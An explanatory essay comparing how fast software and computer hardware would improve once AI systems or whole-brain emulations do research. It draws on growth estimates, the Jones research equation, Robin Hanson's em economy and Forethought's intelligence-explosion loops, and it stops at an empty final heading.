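# Whether digital workers would speed up software or hardware more: advanced AI and whole-brain emulation

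## What software and hardware progress are, and how their speeds are compared

A digital worker is a mind that runs on a computer and can do the mental tasks of a human worker. It can be an AI system or a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about an economy of emulations, calls them "ems". Copying a digital worker costs little beyond the computer the copy needs, and a digital worker can think faster on a faster computer.

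If a firm could copy its best engineer ten thousand times, it could set the copies to work on its programs, its chips, or both. Writers disagree about which would then improve faster, and whether one could get far ahead of the other. Some expect software to improve faster, because nobody has to build a factory to release a better program. Others think that research on chips yields more for the same effort, or that better programs depend on a growing supply of computing power. Hanson pictures programmers who get cheaper along with the computers they run on. All of these writers need the same few definitions and a way to compare the two speeds.

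### What counts as software and what counts as hardware

Software progress means getting more from the same computer. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include nearly everything except the machine itself: the architecture of an AI model, the algorithm that trains it, the choice of data, prompting, and the tools and helper programs around the finished model. They distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does about what an older one did with less computing power, from capability improvements, where a new system does something better than earlier systems or does something they couldn't do at all. The boundary is loose in practice, because a developer who finds a way to train a model with less computing power can either use less or train a larger and more capable model with the same amount.

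Hardware progress means getting more computation per dollar or per watt through better chips. It doesn't include chip production, which means making more chips of the same kind. A firm that buys twice as many of the same Nvidia chips doubles its computing power without any hardware progress. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the same distinction because digital workers can do the research and design behind a better chip, while making more chips also takes physical labour, machines and buildings.

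Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so a thousand chips with software three times as efficient do the work of three thousand chips with the old software. For emulations, effective compute determines how many can run in a building full of computers. Engineers could double that number by installing twice the computing power or by simulating each brain with half the computation.

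### How fast each improves at present

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio rose about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then the ratio nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

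Other measures of chip progress give similar rates. Rahman reports that performance per watt has grown by about 40% a year (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*) and raw speed in 16-bit arithmetic by 36% a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

Production has grown faster than all of these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending for the remaining factor of about 1.7. In Epoch AI's price data, quarterly spending rose from about $22 billion at the start of 2024 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

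Estimates of software progress vary much more. The best-known comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to estimate how much computing power it took to train a model to a given level of performance. The requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which makes software roughly three times as efficient each year. The estimate is now dated, because its data end before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

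Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests of very different difficulty on a common scale of capability, and estimated software progress at about 6× per year, with a range from 1× to 50×. A rate of 50× means that a year of research cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a fiftieth, and 1× means no improvement. In the same month, a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, with estimates from 16× to 60× per year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a level that an earlier model has already reached. It may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because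 developers who follow know that the level can be reached, and often roughly how.

Prices also provide evidence of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Better software, cheaper hardware and competition among sellers all contribute to that fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a figure from the same work with hardware gains removed, which is about 3.2 times a year for open-weight models (models whose developers release the trained parameters) on a set of graduate-level science questions.

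| What improves | Growth per year | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (1.36–1.66×) | 21 months | Epoch AI |
| Training efficiency at fixed text-prediction performance | about 3× (1.8–5.3×) | 8 months | Ho and colleagues |
| Running efficiency at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 7 months | Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Tadepalli |
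| Training efficiency at fixed general capability | about 6× (1–50×) | under 5 months | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| Catch-up training efficiency | 16–60× | 2 to 3 months | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* |

### Why the software figure is so much less certain

A chip's price-performance is simple to calculate, since it is performance divided by price, and both can be looked up or estimated. Both figures can mislead, though. Epoch AI uses peak performance, which can differ considerably from performance on a real workload, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost because those firms have built them mainly for their own data centres.

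Researchers have to infer software efficiency by comparing models from different years that reach the same level of capability and estimating how much less computing power the later one needed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, describes fitting a trend to the capability of leading models, which rises by about 0.6 units a year on the common scale, and then working out how much of that rise better software explains. Software progress is measured as the part that computing power does not explain, so every error in the capability scale or in the estimates of computing power affects the estimate of software progress. For the most advanced commercial models, the computing power figures are often guesses because the developers do not publish them. The MIRI researcher had to leave out proprietary models without good figures, and expected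 the omission to bias the result downwards. The result also depended on whether it was calculated as a median over capability levels, which a few unusual models barely affect, or as a weighted average.

Estimates of software progress also measure different things. Most concern the cost of training a model, but the number of digital workers a firm can employ depends on the cost of running one. Prices are more direct evidence of running costs, but they are noisy. Tadepalli cites raw price declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those declines also reflect changes in hardware and pricing, and the practice of spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Comparing costs over time almost entirely misses capability improvements, because a task that no earlier system could do has no earlier cost to compare.

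Progress also varies between fields. Eth and Davidson collect estimates in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the game figures cover short periods. Algorithms more generally show a similar spread. Nearly half of the algorithm families examined barely improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

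In one estimate, software improves more slowly than chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traced most of the historical gain to changes that help only in very large models. Without those changes, the gain is about 9% a year. Tadepalli pools this estimate with three higher ones, giving half the weight to the one for running costs, and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. That seems a fair reading of the evidence on efficiency. Software has very probably improved faster than chips in recent years, though the margin could be slight or enormous.

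Hardware and software progress can be hard to separate in practice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Chips with faster memory could explain part of the gap and better code for serving the models another part, so anyone measuring progress would have to divide the gap between hardware and software.

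### The research equation

Present rates describe a world in which people still direct most of the research. To ask what happens when the researchers themselves run on computers, economists use an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on growth in the 1990s. Tadepalli writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of software relative to some starting year, or the number of computations a dollar buys. dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is the current research effort, counted in researchers of a standard quality, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

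The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because many of them work on the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ R^λ A^(−β), so each doubling of the technology cuts the growth rate that a given effort can sustain by a factor of 2^β. In AI research, some easy gains can be made only once, and Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data.

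The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research as the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research into it doubles. If no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling the research multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the technology's growth rate settles at r times that rate. Researchers therefore estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

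With human researchers, a high r does not produce acceleration by itself, because better software does not create more people. The number of digital researchers, however, grows as the technology improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and if chip performance per dollar doubles, the same budget can run twice as many. R is then proportional to A, so with λ = 1 the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(1−β). Each doubling of the technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β) and the time to the next doubling by 2^(β−1), which equals 2^(1/r − 1).

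Everything turns on whether r lies above or below 1. The table takes a first doubling of six months and holds r fixed throughout.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

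Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement. The cases differ little early on. The second doubling takes 7.1 months at r = 0.8 and 5.3 months at r = 1.2, which would be hard to tell apart with measurements as rough as those for software. Duplicated effort (λ below 1) slows the divergence by changing the multiplier to 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same mechanism with research papers. Suppose one digital researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two researchers need three months for the first of these, and the resulting four need four and a half months for the second. Progress keeps slowing but never stops. If instead the second doubling takes only three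 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the previous one, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

No real technology keeps doubling forever. Forethought expects r to drop below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, so that growth accelerates only in the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Its historical example of acceleration is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double after the year 0 but only 40 years to double after 1960. More people grew more food and found better ways to grow it, so for most of that time each doubling took less time than the last.

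### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about software and hardware: which improves faster now, which would speed up more when digital workers arrive, and which would keep accelerating afterwards. The answers can differ because each depends on a different part of the equation.

A field may be progressing quickly mainly because many researchers have recently joined it. Eth and Davidson note that algorithms in general improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer scientists grew by about 7%, which would make r about 4, though they warn that the assumptions are questionable. AI software has improved much faster, but the leading laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year. Tadepalli estimates r for AI software at only 1.07, which would suggest a lower return on added effort than for algorithms in general.

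The jump in the pace of progress when digital workers arrive depends on how much research effort rises and on how well extra minds can replace whatever else the research needs. If the firm has a thousand human researchers and its ten thousand copies are just as good, research effort rises elevenfold. The pace of progress then rises elevenfold if λ is 1, or a little over threefold if λ is 0.5. This calculation doesn't depend on the starting rate, so a technology that is progressing slowly today could see the larger jump. But R in the equation counts only researchers. If progress also has to wait for experiments, training runs or a factory, ten thousand more engineers speed it up by less. For software, Eth and Davidson roughly guess that fully automating AI research might cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two.

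Whether the acceleration lasts depends on r. In two invented cases, each technology has a digital workforce that grows only as that technology improves. Software starts with a doubling time of 8 months and an r of 0.8, and chips start with a doubling time of 21 months and an r of 1.2. Software improves faster for years, but its fifth doubling takes 16 months, while the chips' fifth takes about 13.

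In a real firm, software and hardware research would share a workforce, since the number of digital workers depends on effective compute, and a gain in either adds staff to both. Forethought therefore adds the two values of r, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1, even if neither value does alone. This is because, with equal effort on each and no duplicated work, software rises with cumulative research to the power of its r, chips rise with it to the power of theirs, and the workforce rises with the product of the two. Both technologies then speed up or slow down together, and the ratio of their growth rates approaches the ratio of their r values, whichever led at the start. Forethought puts r at around 1 for software and well above that for chip technology, which would favour hardware. However, this assumes that a better chip design adds workers as quickly as a better program does,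 whereas a new design adds none until a factory has made the chips.

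## Hanson's emulation economy: programmers who get cheaper along with their computers

Robin Hanson's forecast starts from what a digital worker costs to employ, which the comparison so far has left out. In October 2014 he was writing a book about a society of brain emulations ("ems") and asked programmers for help, because he considered his own knowledge of software engineering limited. In *Em Software Engineering Bleg* (a "bleg" is a blog post that begs for something), Hanson (2014) gave them nine premises and asked how the tools and habits of em programmers would differ from today's. He later posted the resulting excerpt from his draft as *Em Software Results*, and he kept its main conclusions in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016).

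Hanson expects most software to improve about as fast as hardware, as he thinks it has for decades. He makes an exception for the software that runs the ems, which he expects to improve quickly at first and then hardly at all.

### What Hanson assumes

In Hanson's scenario, engineers make ems by scanning human brains, and ems then do almost all work, including software engineering. Other software has improved too, but there are so many tasks it can't do that more income goes to renting ems than to renting other programs. Hanson judges from past progress that artificial intelligence built by other means will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

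Wages fall steeply because adding a worker requires only a computer and a copy of an existing em. If a programmer em earns far more than its computer costs to rent, employers can profit by renting another computer and running another copy, and they keep doing so until most of the gap is gone. Hanson estimates that by the time engineers have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The best programmers earn little more than the rest because they are just as easy to copy.

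In his Econlib review, Bryan Caplan quotes two conditions from Hanson's book for em wages to fall to subsistence: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to avoid competing with each other. Caplan finds some of the book's claims badly overconfident, but he accepts this one. Malthus's theory, in which population outgrows output and wages sink to subsistence, has failed for biological humans for centuries, but Caplan thinks it fits minds that can be copied like software.

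After the initial drop in price, an hour of em labour gets cheaper about as fast as computing does, because computing makes up most of its cost.

Hanson also assumes that the price of hardware will fall faster than its speed rises. For a long time hardware got both cheaper and faster. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 ran at 2 million cycles a second and its Core 2 Duo of 2006 at 2.93 billion, nearly 1,500 times as many. Chip makers then turned to putting several processors on one chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. Work that can be divided this way is called parallel, and work whose steps must follow one another is called serial. Brain emulation is highly parallel, so ems get the full benefit of cheaper chips, while many ordinary programs don't.

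Ems typically run at about a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects the cost of running one to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, so an hour of thought costs about the same whether it takes the em an hour or 3.6 seconds. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an em that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. If computing costs c per hour of thought and memory costs m per hour of real time, an hour of thought at s times human speed costs c + m/s. At a thousand times human speed, the memory cost of an hour of thought is a thousandth of that at human speed, so a firm saves nothing by running its programmers slowly.

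A firm can also store a copy of the em who has just written a program, and run it later to answer questions or make changes. A designer can sketch a system and then split into many temporary copies, each building one part and negotiating with the others over how the parts connect. Hanson doesn't assume that the copies can merge afterwards, so whatever they learn is lost unless they pass it on before they end.

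### The price of a programmer relative to a computer

Hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, while the cost of hiring a programmer has hardly fallen. In *Em Software Results*, Hanson argues that this difference explains much of modern programming. Programmers use high-level languages, in which one line stands for many machine instructions, and tools that take over chores such as checking data types or freeing unused memory. They also hide the details of one part of a program from people working on the rest (abstraction) and build programs from separable parts (modularity). Programs written this way waste computing power but take fewer hours to write.

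In an invented example, an engineer could spend 100 hours making a working program run on half the computing power. At $100 an hour, the work costs $10,000. The program would otherwise use $40,000 of computing over its life at today's prices, so the work saves $20,000. Hardware prices then keep halving. After three halvings, ems arrive and the wage drops to $1 an hour.

| Who does the work, and when | Cost of 100 hours | Computing saved | Saved per dollar spent |
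|---|---|---|---|
| Human, today | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2 |
| Human, after one halving | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| Human, after three halvings | $10,000 | $2,500 | $0.25 |
| Em, after three halvings | $100 | $2,500 | $25 |
| Em, after four halvings | $50 | $1,250 | $25 |
| Em, after six halvings | $12.50 | $312.50 | $25 |

With a human engineer, the job stops being profitable as hardware gets cheaper, even though the program hasn't changed. The arrival of ems makes it profitable again at once, and the return then stays at $25 however cheap hardware becomes. Hanson therefore predicts "a big one-time shift back" towards performance, followed by a long period in which the trade-off hardly changes.

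The price of computing doesn't affect whether an em should tune a program. Suppose an hour of em thought takes E units of computing, each unit costs p, and wages are k times the hardware cost, with k between 1 and 4. An hour of em work then costs k × E × p, and saving S units of computing is worth S × p. Since p appears in both, tuning is worthwhile if each hour of it saves more than k × E units, or k times the computing the em uses in that hour.

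Estimates of k vary. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey asks whether em wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and suspects that Hanson means something closer to 50%. A comment under the review, apparently Hanson's, guesses 10%. The difference affects how well ems live, but it has little effect on their code as long as k stays steady.

Ems still wouldn't tune every program, because emulating a programmer's brain takes far more computation than running a small program now and then. François-René Rideau, a programmer whose suggestions Hanson published with his request on Overcoming Bias, expected machine time to be much cheaper than brain time wherever the work could run in parallel. He imagined ems using computers to search huge numbers of possible programs, and writing in languages that were both very abstract and very efficient.

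The example also holds the program's workload fixed. If people use a program twice as much each time hardware halves in price, its computing bill stays the same, and a human engineer's tuning saves as much money as before. Wasteful code is therefore rational today for programs whose use grows slowly, but much less so for those that fill data centres.

Other changes would push in the same direction as cheap programmers. Hanson expects ems to buy fewer niche products, so each program would serve more users and justify more tuning. A firm that has stored a copy of the original author also has less need for code that a stranger can follow. Larger projects would have the opposite effect, favouring abstraction and modular design. And since the ratio of wages to hardware prices would stay about constant, a language or tool that suited that ratio would remain useful for much longer than today's do.

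Tuning of this kind is software progress, because it lets the same computer do more. But the gain comes only once, because an industry that had removed the waste from its programs would need better algorithms to improve them further, and low wages alone don't produce those.

### Fast programmers and slow programs

To a programmer who thinks a thousand times faster, each wait for a computer feels a thousand times longer. If a tool takes ten seconds to check a program, a human barely notices, but for an em at the typical speed the wait lasts nearly three hours. More processors speed up only the parallel part of the task. Rideau cites Amdahl's law, which states that if a fraction f of a task is serial, N processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/N), which can never exceed 1/f. If 5% of the ten-second check is serial, it takes at least half a second with any number of processors, which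 is more than eight minutes for the em. Rideau also cites Gustafson's law, a more hopeful observation that people with more processors take on larger tasks, in which the serial part can be a smaller share.

Hanson concludes that serial programs will become less valuable relative to both ems and parallel programs. When hardware gets cheaper, a parallel program can use more processors, while a serial program gains only from a faster chip. Em programmers would run automatic checks in parallel or do without them. If parallel programs prove too hard to write, ems might do more tasks unaided, and software in general would be worth less.

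Some readers thought Hanson was exaggerating. One who claimed a fairly detailed knowledge of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, wrote on Overcoming Bias that compilers for most languages aren't inherently serial. Another objected that compiling even a very large program takes billions of times less computation than simulating a brain. The first objection is the better answer to Hanson, because needing less computation doesn't shorten a serial wait.

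Hanson expects speed to change how firms organise work on programs that can run in parallel and don't have to interact with slower physical systems. A project that takes a hundred engineer-years today needs many engineers, who have to coordinate. He imagines a single engineer working on it for a subjective century at a million times human speed and finishing in about 53 minutes. This engineer can develop a personal style and elaborate private tools. Short-lived copies look for bugs or try out designs for a module, report to the main copy and then end. Others specialise in whole subsystems, and younger copies continue the project when older ones are past their best.

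Hanson thinks that a mind becomes too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, which limits how long the lone engineer can keep working. One reader doubted this because brain ageing is mostly cell damage, which an emulation needn't reproduce. The reply was that neural networks also lose adaptability when they work on one thing for too long, but nobody can settle the question without an em to observe.

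Small teams would survive where a project needs different temperaments, or where outsiders have to test and certify the result, and they would still use abstraction and modular design to understand each other. Distance would hinder them more than it hinders human teams, because fast ems in separate places need local copies of shared software libraries, and those copies diverge. Rideau compared changing a library shared by such ems to agreeing on a standards document among humans.

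Another reader asked why software development should speed up relative to the rest of business, when ems also do everything else. Hanson's premises partly answer this, because developers racing to market would run much faster than other ems. To an em at a thousand times human speed, those 53 minutes last about five weeks, which is still very short for a century's work. Investors might then put most of their effort into deciding when to start a project, and two teams would race only if the same sudden event had prompted both to start.

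### How the balance shifts during the em era

Hanson expects the software and hardware designs for running emulations to improve only slightly after the first rapid gains. In his scenario, brains are still poorly understood, so engineers can adjust an emulation in a limited number of ways but can't usefully reorganise it. He expects other software to keep pace with hardware, because algorithms in many areas of computer science have done so for decades.

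As a result, programs slowly become cheaper relative to ems. When hardware halves in price, an hour of em thought costs half as much. If other software meanwhile doubles in efficiency, a task that a program can do costs a quarter as much. After five such rounds, the em's hour costs 1/32 of what it did and the program's task about 1/1,000, making the program 32 times cheaper relative to the em. In *Variations*, the book's chapter on trends within the em era, Hanson therefore expects workplaces to move towards ems and parallel programs, and away from serial programs and tools that aren't computers. Bulldozers improve more slowly than em hardware, so he expects them to contribute a shrinking part of the value that firms produce, and programs a growing part.

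This forecast about value depends on how easily firms can substitute programs for ems, which Hanson leaves unstated. When a tool gets cheaper, firms use more of it but pay less for each unit, so its share of total spending can rise or fall. It rises only if firms can easily use the tool in place of other things (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If firms need ems and programs in fairly fixed proportions, cheaper programs would take a smaller share, and ems would be the bottleneck.

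Once emulation software stops improving in Hanson's economy, the number of ems grows only when hardware becomes cheaper or more plentiful. Better software for other tasks makes existing ems more productive but doesn't add any. Software progress therefore feeds back into research much more weakly than in the earlier cases, where the digital workforce grew whenever either software or chips improved.

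Growth in Hanson's scenario comes mostly from production, because factories can make computers, and therefore workers, as fast as they make other capital. He estimates that the em economy doubles every few weeks, based on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the long-run trend in growth rates. He thinks innovation matters less to this growth than to ours, and that the speed of em thought adds little.

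One reader suggested that the first firm with ems could have them improve the emulation code and so turn its lead into a monopoly. A reply pointed out that the first developers of most products have the same opportunity but don't usually become monopolists. Another argued that runaway improvement is far more likely in a designed AI than in a copied brain whose workings nobody understands. Hanson has debated this subject at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman.

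### What readers disputed

A reader of Overcoming Bias accused Hanson of assuming, without argument, that ems would speed up the writing of software more than the invention of hardware. The reply, apparently from Hanson, was that he had claimed only that the software that runs ems would improve more slowly than other software. The text supports him, since it has other software improving about as fast as hardware, though that parity is a loose average over algorithms that have improved at very different rates. The reader still noticed a real gap, because Hanson's evidence for parity comes from decades in which humans did both kinds of research, and he gives no reason why it should hold when ems take over. In his example, a lone engineer does a century of programming in an hour. The excerpt has no comparable example for chips, and making one involves physical steps that don't speed up with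 thought.

In another exchange on the page, a reader worried that hardware might outpace software. When someone asked what kind of computing project better hardware could harm, the reader answered that a program may need rewriting to compete with others that exploit the new machines, and that if hardware improves fast enough, the rewritten program "just keeps lagging farther and farther behind." The example was *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game that, according to another reader, went through at least three engines (the underlying software of a game), with most of the work redone each time. Engines are themselves software, so the game is a better example of software trying to keep up with other software.

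Software would fall further behind hardware only if ems sped up rewriting less than they sped up hardware development. If hardware performance doubles every D years and a rewrite takes T years, the newest machines will be 2^(T/D) times as fast as those the finished program was designed for. With a three-year rewrite and a doubling every 18 months, that factor is 4. If ems made hardware progress three times as fast but rewriting only twice as fast, it would grow to 8. If they sped up both equally, it would stay at 4. Rewriting is unlikely to lag in Hanson's scenario, where one em can spend a subjective century rewriting a program in under an hour, unless the new program needs long tests against something slow.

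The reply in the thread was that new hardware mostly hasn't required new software, which is why people write in high-level languages instead of machine code. A compiler translates the same program for each new machine, and the gain is often automatic. This describes the decades of rising clock speeds well but fits Hanson's future less well, because a serial program gains nothing from a chip with more processors but no faster ones, so someone has to restructure it. Low wages would also encourage code tuned to one particular machine, which needs the most work when the machine changes. Ems could afford more rewriting than human firms can, but they would also need more of it. Hanson has since discussed a broader version of the problem, the "rot" that he thinks eventually dooms large programs, in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*.

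Readers also disputed his view of tools. Hanson had written that firms would employ only extremely productive ems, who would have little interest in tools "for dummies". One reader replied that such tools hardly exist. Large programs are hard for everyone, the reader argued, so abstraction and standard design patterns protect every programmer from mistakes. Brilliant ems would use their extra ability to build more complicated programs. The reply, again apparently Hanson's, was that he hadn't dismissed all tools, and that many designers surely consider how able their users are. The reader answered that most effort in the field goes into problems that trouble good and bad programmers about equally.

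The reader's argument is the stronger one, but it affects only part of Hanson's forecast. Low wages still make abstraction less worthwhile when it mainly saves programmers' time, however good the programmers are, but they can't replace it when a program would otherwise be too complex for any mind to manage. Each case probably applies to some programs, which suggests that ems would return to hand-tuned code less than Hanson predicts. They might keep abstraction for the overall design and tune only the parts that use the most computing.

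### Whether ems would come first

All of this assumes that ems arrive well before other software can do their jobs. A reader with more than twenty years in software thought the discoveries needed to build an em would first produce specialised programming AI, and compared asking how ems would write software to asking how much hay a horseless carriage needs. McCluskey's Bayesian Investor review also found Hanson's timing among the most uncertain parts of the book, since it requires ems to live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds AI from scratch. Hanson suggests that the em era might last a year or two. At a thousand times human speed, ems would experience that as one or two thousand years, which is a long time for the world's best engineers to make so little progress on such a valuable problem.

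Hanson has argued that human-like minds can remain competitive. *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that human brains still earn more than half of world income, far more than computer hardware and software cost. His *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists the usual reasons to expect other software to outcompete human-like minds even on equal hardware: it could have more reliable memory, scale better and be easier to understand and modify. The income figure describes who does the work now, so it can't show which kind of digital mind engineers will build first. So far, firms use AI systems to write programs, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

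The relative-price argument also applies to AI programmers, but for them the return on tuning a program keeps rising instead of leveling off. An hour of an em's work always takes about the same amount of computing (E in the earlier calculation), whereas better software keeps reducing the amount an AI system needs for work of a given quality. If chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year and running efficiency by a factor of about 3, as the estimates for fixed performance suggest, an hour of AI programming gets 4.5 times cheaper each year while computing gets 1.5 times cheaper. The return on tuning then triples every year. The efficiency figure is rough and comes from science questions, not programming, but any steady gain in efficiency would keep the return rising.

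## The view that software pulls ahead because it needs no factories

AI systems, unlike whole-brain emulations, can keep reducing the computing power their work takes. People who expect software to pull ahead start from this difference. A laboratory that finds a way to run its AI researchers with less computing power can run more of them on the chips it already has, without waiting for a factory to make more.

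Tom Davidson and his co-authors, mostly at the research organisation Forethought, have developed this argument in the most detail. They expect software progress to speed up first, and software to improve a great deal before better chips arrive. They don't claim that software would stay ahead forever. They estimate that chip research is more likely than software research to keep accelerating once AI systems do all the research.

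### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI, and the resulting systems improve them further. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems take over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print the circuits. The same factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and operate the factories, so the numbers of chips, AI systems and robots grow together.

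Training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing a new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Even if AI systems took over software and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before the first better chips were ready.

Forethought expects digital workers to take over software research first. The work happens entirely on computers, and an AI lab can observe its own staff and generate the training data it needs. Chip research is mental work too, but its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI. Testing a new chip process also requires a physical experiment. Automating chip production would require capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI to advance.

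A developer in a hurry would also start with software. Forethought expects it to begin with whatever takes effect soonest, such as fine-tuning (a short round of extra training for a finished model), and to move effort into chip design as the quick gains run out. Some of software's early lead would therefore come from developers assigning their digital workers to it first, regardless of the returns in each field.

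Software could pull far ahead of hardware even without an explosion. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7, so progress slows from the start. The first doubling after automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by about 49% a year, and its growth rate would have to rise more than tenfold to match that pace.

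### How likely each loop is to accelerate, and how far it could go

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought is less certain, and gives odds that progress in each loop would keep accelerating by itself once AI systems do all the work. It also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits, and calls all of these numbers very rough.

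| Loop | Chance of accelerating alone | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

Twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, make a trillionfold improvement. Chip production has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That alone puts the returns at 1, and better robots raise them further. Scarce raw materials could lower the returns, but historically innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The odds exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

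Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would already be 82.5%, and the two combined could accelerate even if neither would separately. The 75% estimate therefore makes sense only if the same conditions would tend to hold back both.

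The estimate of room for growth is better grounded for chips than for software. Forethought expects about two orders of magnitude of improvement from present chip designs, and about six in total before chips reach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for an ordinary irreversible computation. No comparable law supports its software estimate of about twelve orders of magnitude. Forethought starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs while growing up, and supposes that the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would then gain five orders of magnitude. The other seven come from guesses about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

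Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, breaks such guesses into parts. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, so a system with more data to learn from might do 10 to 100,000 times better. Better-chosen data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and direct communication between copies a factor of 3 to 10. Multiplying seven such guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude above the brain. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of that range to 10 because some gains may be counted twice, and they estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement between the first fully automated research and the limit.

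Forethought's researchers concede that nobody has seen gains on this scale. Training a model equal to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became about 100 times more efficient in three years, and Epoch AI has not reported a much larger gain over any period. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought's paper cites as sceptics, doubt that an explosion driven by software would continue beyond a tenfold gain. If they are right, software would then stall until better chips arrived. Forethought's own scenarios include a milder version of this, in which a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain and a slower, longer acceleration follows once chips improve too.

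### How researchers estimate r for AI software

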